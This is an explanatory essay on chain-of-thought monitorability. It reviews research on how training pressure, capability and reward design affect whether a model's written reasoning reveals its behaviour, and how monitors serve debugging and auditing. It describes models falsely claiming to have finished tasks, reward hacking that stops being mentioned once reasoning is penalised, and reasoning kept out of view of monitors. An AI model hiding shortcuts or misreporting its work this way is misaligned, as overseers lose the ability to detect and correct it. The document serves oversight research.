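A developer can consider monitorability when choosing a model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model at high reasoning effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation or slightly lower performance a "monitorability tax". The comparison used only one training run for each model size, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well.

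The averages hide large differences between behaviours. In one set of tasks, models lacked tools or information they needed, and some claimed to have finished anyway. The monitors missed some of these false claims. A model can make such a claim without reasoning through it first, so the argument from necessity gives no reason to expect a trace of it in the chain of thought. Monitorability was also very low in a test of whether models side with the user when judging personal disputes.

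Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder test questions. This need not contradict the argument from necessity, because most of their tests planted hints, and a model can copy a hint without working anything out, however hard the question is. The argument depends on whether the behaviour the reader is looking for needs written steps, and the difficulty of the whole task can be a poor guide to that.

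In the tests by Guan and colleagues, OpenAI's models scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek and Kimi models. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because all the monitors were also OpenAI models and may read other OpenAI models' chains of thought more easily.

### How training changes what a model writes

Training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no direct incentive to make its chain of thought look good. In two large OpenAI training runs, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then mostly tracked chain length.

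Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and found that the effect on monitorability depended on the training data. In the first 300 steps, the monitorability score rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following tasks but only 0.06 with science questions. These figures come from the best checkpoint in that period, so they partly reflect luck. Monitorability did not reliably improve when task performance did. They attribute the gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the reasoning. This means a chain can become more useful for prediction even if it explains the answer no better than before.

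Penalising what the model writes is more dangerous. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

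If shortcuts also became 26% more common, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number that the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

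A general test may also miss the effects of pressure on a narrow set of topics. When Guan and colleagues deliberately penalised a model for writing about three topics, only one of their 13 evaluations showed a drop. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the chain of thought is still informative about every kind of behaviour.

### Reasoning that never appears in the chain

A chain can also lose value as evidence without any pressure on it, because models can do more tasks without a chain as they get better at predicting text. Pachocki and colleagues found this link at OpenAI, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of it.

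Pachocki and colleagues also measured how well models can control what appears in their chains of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this ability. The researchers call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could reason silently may still write its reasoning down. But they expect chains to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

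Direct tests have begun to show this. In its safety documentation for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reports that the model is less monitorable than earlier ones on the company's standard evaluations. The reassuring results of December 2025 therefore can't be assumed to hold for later models. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

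### Training for informative chains

Developers could also train models to write more informative chains. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain when it makes the model's own output easier to predict. For each prompt, the model writes several chains, each followed by an output. The training then compares how probable an output is after its own chain with its average probability across all the chains:

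reward = (1 / output length) × ln(probability after its own chain / average probability across the chains).

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other chains. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the answer is equally likely after every chain, the chain adds no information about it beyond the prompt, and the reward is zero. The method concentrates on the least informative chains. A second term penalises changes in which outputs follow a given chain, so that the model can't easily raise its reward by using ordinary words with a private meaning.

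The reward does not guarantee that a chain reveals what a monitor cares about. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper on the same objective, splits the information into two parts. If *X* is the prompt, *Z* the chain, *O* the output and *Y* a property of the output, such as whether it contains a shortcut, then

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*).

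Training raises the left side, but the entire increase could be in the last term. For instance, the chain could become more informative about the wording of the output without becoming more informative about shortcuts.

Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains, as developers do to save money. A language model judge rated how complete and readable the chains were on a scale from 0 to 4. After this training, the average rating on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. But the judge had no access to the network's internal computation, so it could also give a high rating to a complete and readable rationalisation.

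A second experiment tests this more directly. It started with a small Qwen model that had been trained under pressure from a monitor, after which its chains revealed almost none of its shortcuts on programming problems.

| Version of the model | Shortcuts flagged | Honest solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Trained with both terms | 37.4% | 3.9% |
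| Trained without the second term | 54.5% | 20.1% |

A model rewarded simply for length wrote chains about as long as those of the version trained with both terms, but the monitor flagged only 3.9% of its shortcuts. Longer chains are usually more informative, but added length alone isn't enough to make them so.

Anwar and colleagues prefer the version trained with both terms. It would score 0.36 on the measure used by Guan and colleagues, compared with 0.44 for the version without the second term. But if one solution in ten contained a shortcut, about 52% of the monitor's flags would be right with the two-term version, compared with 23% with the other, so a person checking them would waste much less time. Even with the two-term version, the monitor missed more than 60% of the shortcuts. The method also made chains more useful for predicting unsafe behaviour in models whose chains had not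 first been degraded. This suggests that developers can improve chains as well as avoid damaging them.

### Debugging

For debugging, a developer can use the chain as a list of possible causes. Suppose an agent that processes invoices converts euros at the wrong rate, and its chain mentions a rate from an old file. The developer can check the trajectory to see whether the agent opened that file, then replace the file and run the task again. If the error disappears, the test has identified a cause, whether or not the chain was faithful. If the error remains, the chain pointed to the wrong cause, and the developer has lost a few minutes.

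One clean run isn't enough to rule out an intermittent error. If the agent makes the mistake in half of its runs, five clean runs in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

A developer who trains or tunes the agent should score it on its behaviour, such as whether the invoice total is right, and not on whether its chain of thought mentions the problem. Google's training run shows how scoring the chain can remove evidence of a fault without fixing it.

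### Auditing

An auditor should treat a written admission as a reason to investigate and a clean chain as limited evidence of good conduct. How limited depends on how often the monitor catches the behaviour and how common the behaviour is. The table assumes that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest cases:

| Cases with the behaviour | Share of them flagged | Flagged cases that have it | Unflagged cases that have it |
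|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 36% | 8.1% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

The second row assumes a detection rate close to the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints. At that rate, a clean chain lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.1%. In the third row, the monitor is as good as in the first, but more than 98% of its flags are false alarms. An organisation that punished every flagged agent or employee would nearly always be wrong, although a quick second check of each flag could still be worthwhile.

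The auditor can estimate these rates separately for each kind of case by planting known cases of the behaviour in realistic work. If a monitor catches all 20 planted cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence, and real cases may be less obvious than planted ones. The auditor needs to repeat the measurement whenever the model, its effort level or the monitor changes.

The monitor should read the actions and results along with the chain. An auditor also needs to know whether the text is the full chain, because a detection rate measured on full chains doesn't apply to summaries. Guan and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and the Claude 4 series gave outside users only a summary.

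When a case looks doubtful, the auditor can ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint. OpenAI found that this improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned at low effort. Most of the benefit came from the model's reasoning before answering the follow-up. A monitor that saw only the answer improved less, so an auditor without access to the reasoning should expect a smaller benefit.

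### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An organisation shouldn't give someone a model's chain of thought as the reason for a decision about them, because even a good argument in it may have had little to do with the result. Asking the model afterwards to explain its decision is no better, because OpenAI's follow-up tests suggest that models reveal less in their replies to users than in their reasoning.

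When a written rule decides a case, a person or a program should apply the rule and cite it as the reason. For the loan application, a program can divide debts by income and compare the result with 40%. The applicant can then check the figures and dispute a wrong one, which isn't possible with a claim about what influenced a model.

Where the model has to use judgement, the organisation can test the reasons before giving them to the applicant. It could run the application 20 times as submitted and 20 times with the debts reduced to 38% of income. If the model recommends refusal in 19 of the first 20 runs and 2 of the second 20, the debts mattered. The organisation can then tell the applicant that lower debts would probably have changed the recommendation, but not that the debts were the only reason for it.

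Ruling out an improper influence requires testing more applications. Suppose changing the postcode would alter 2% of decisions. A test on 20 applications would miss this two-thirds of the time, while a test on 150 would find at least one changed decision 95% of the time, provided that repeated runs separate real changes from chance. If the organisation can neither run such tests nor give a reason that a person has checked, it can't explain the decision, and a person should decide again from the application itself.
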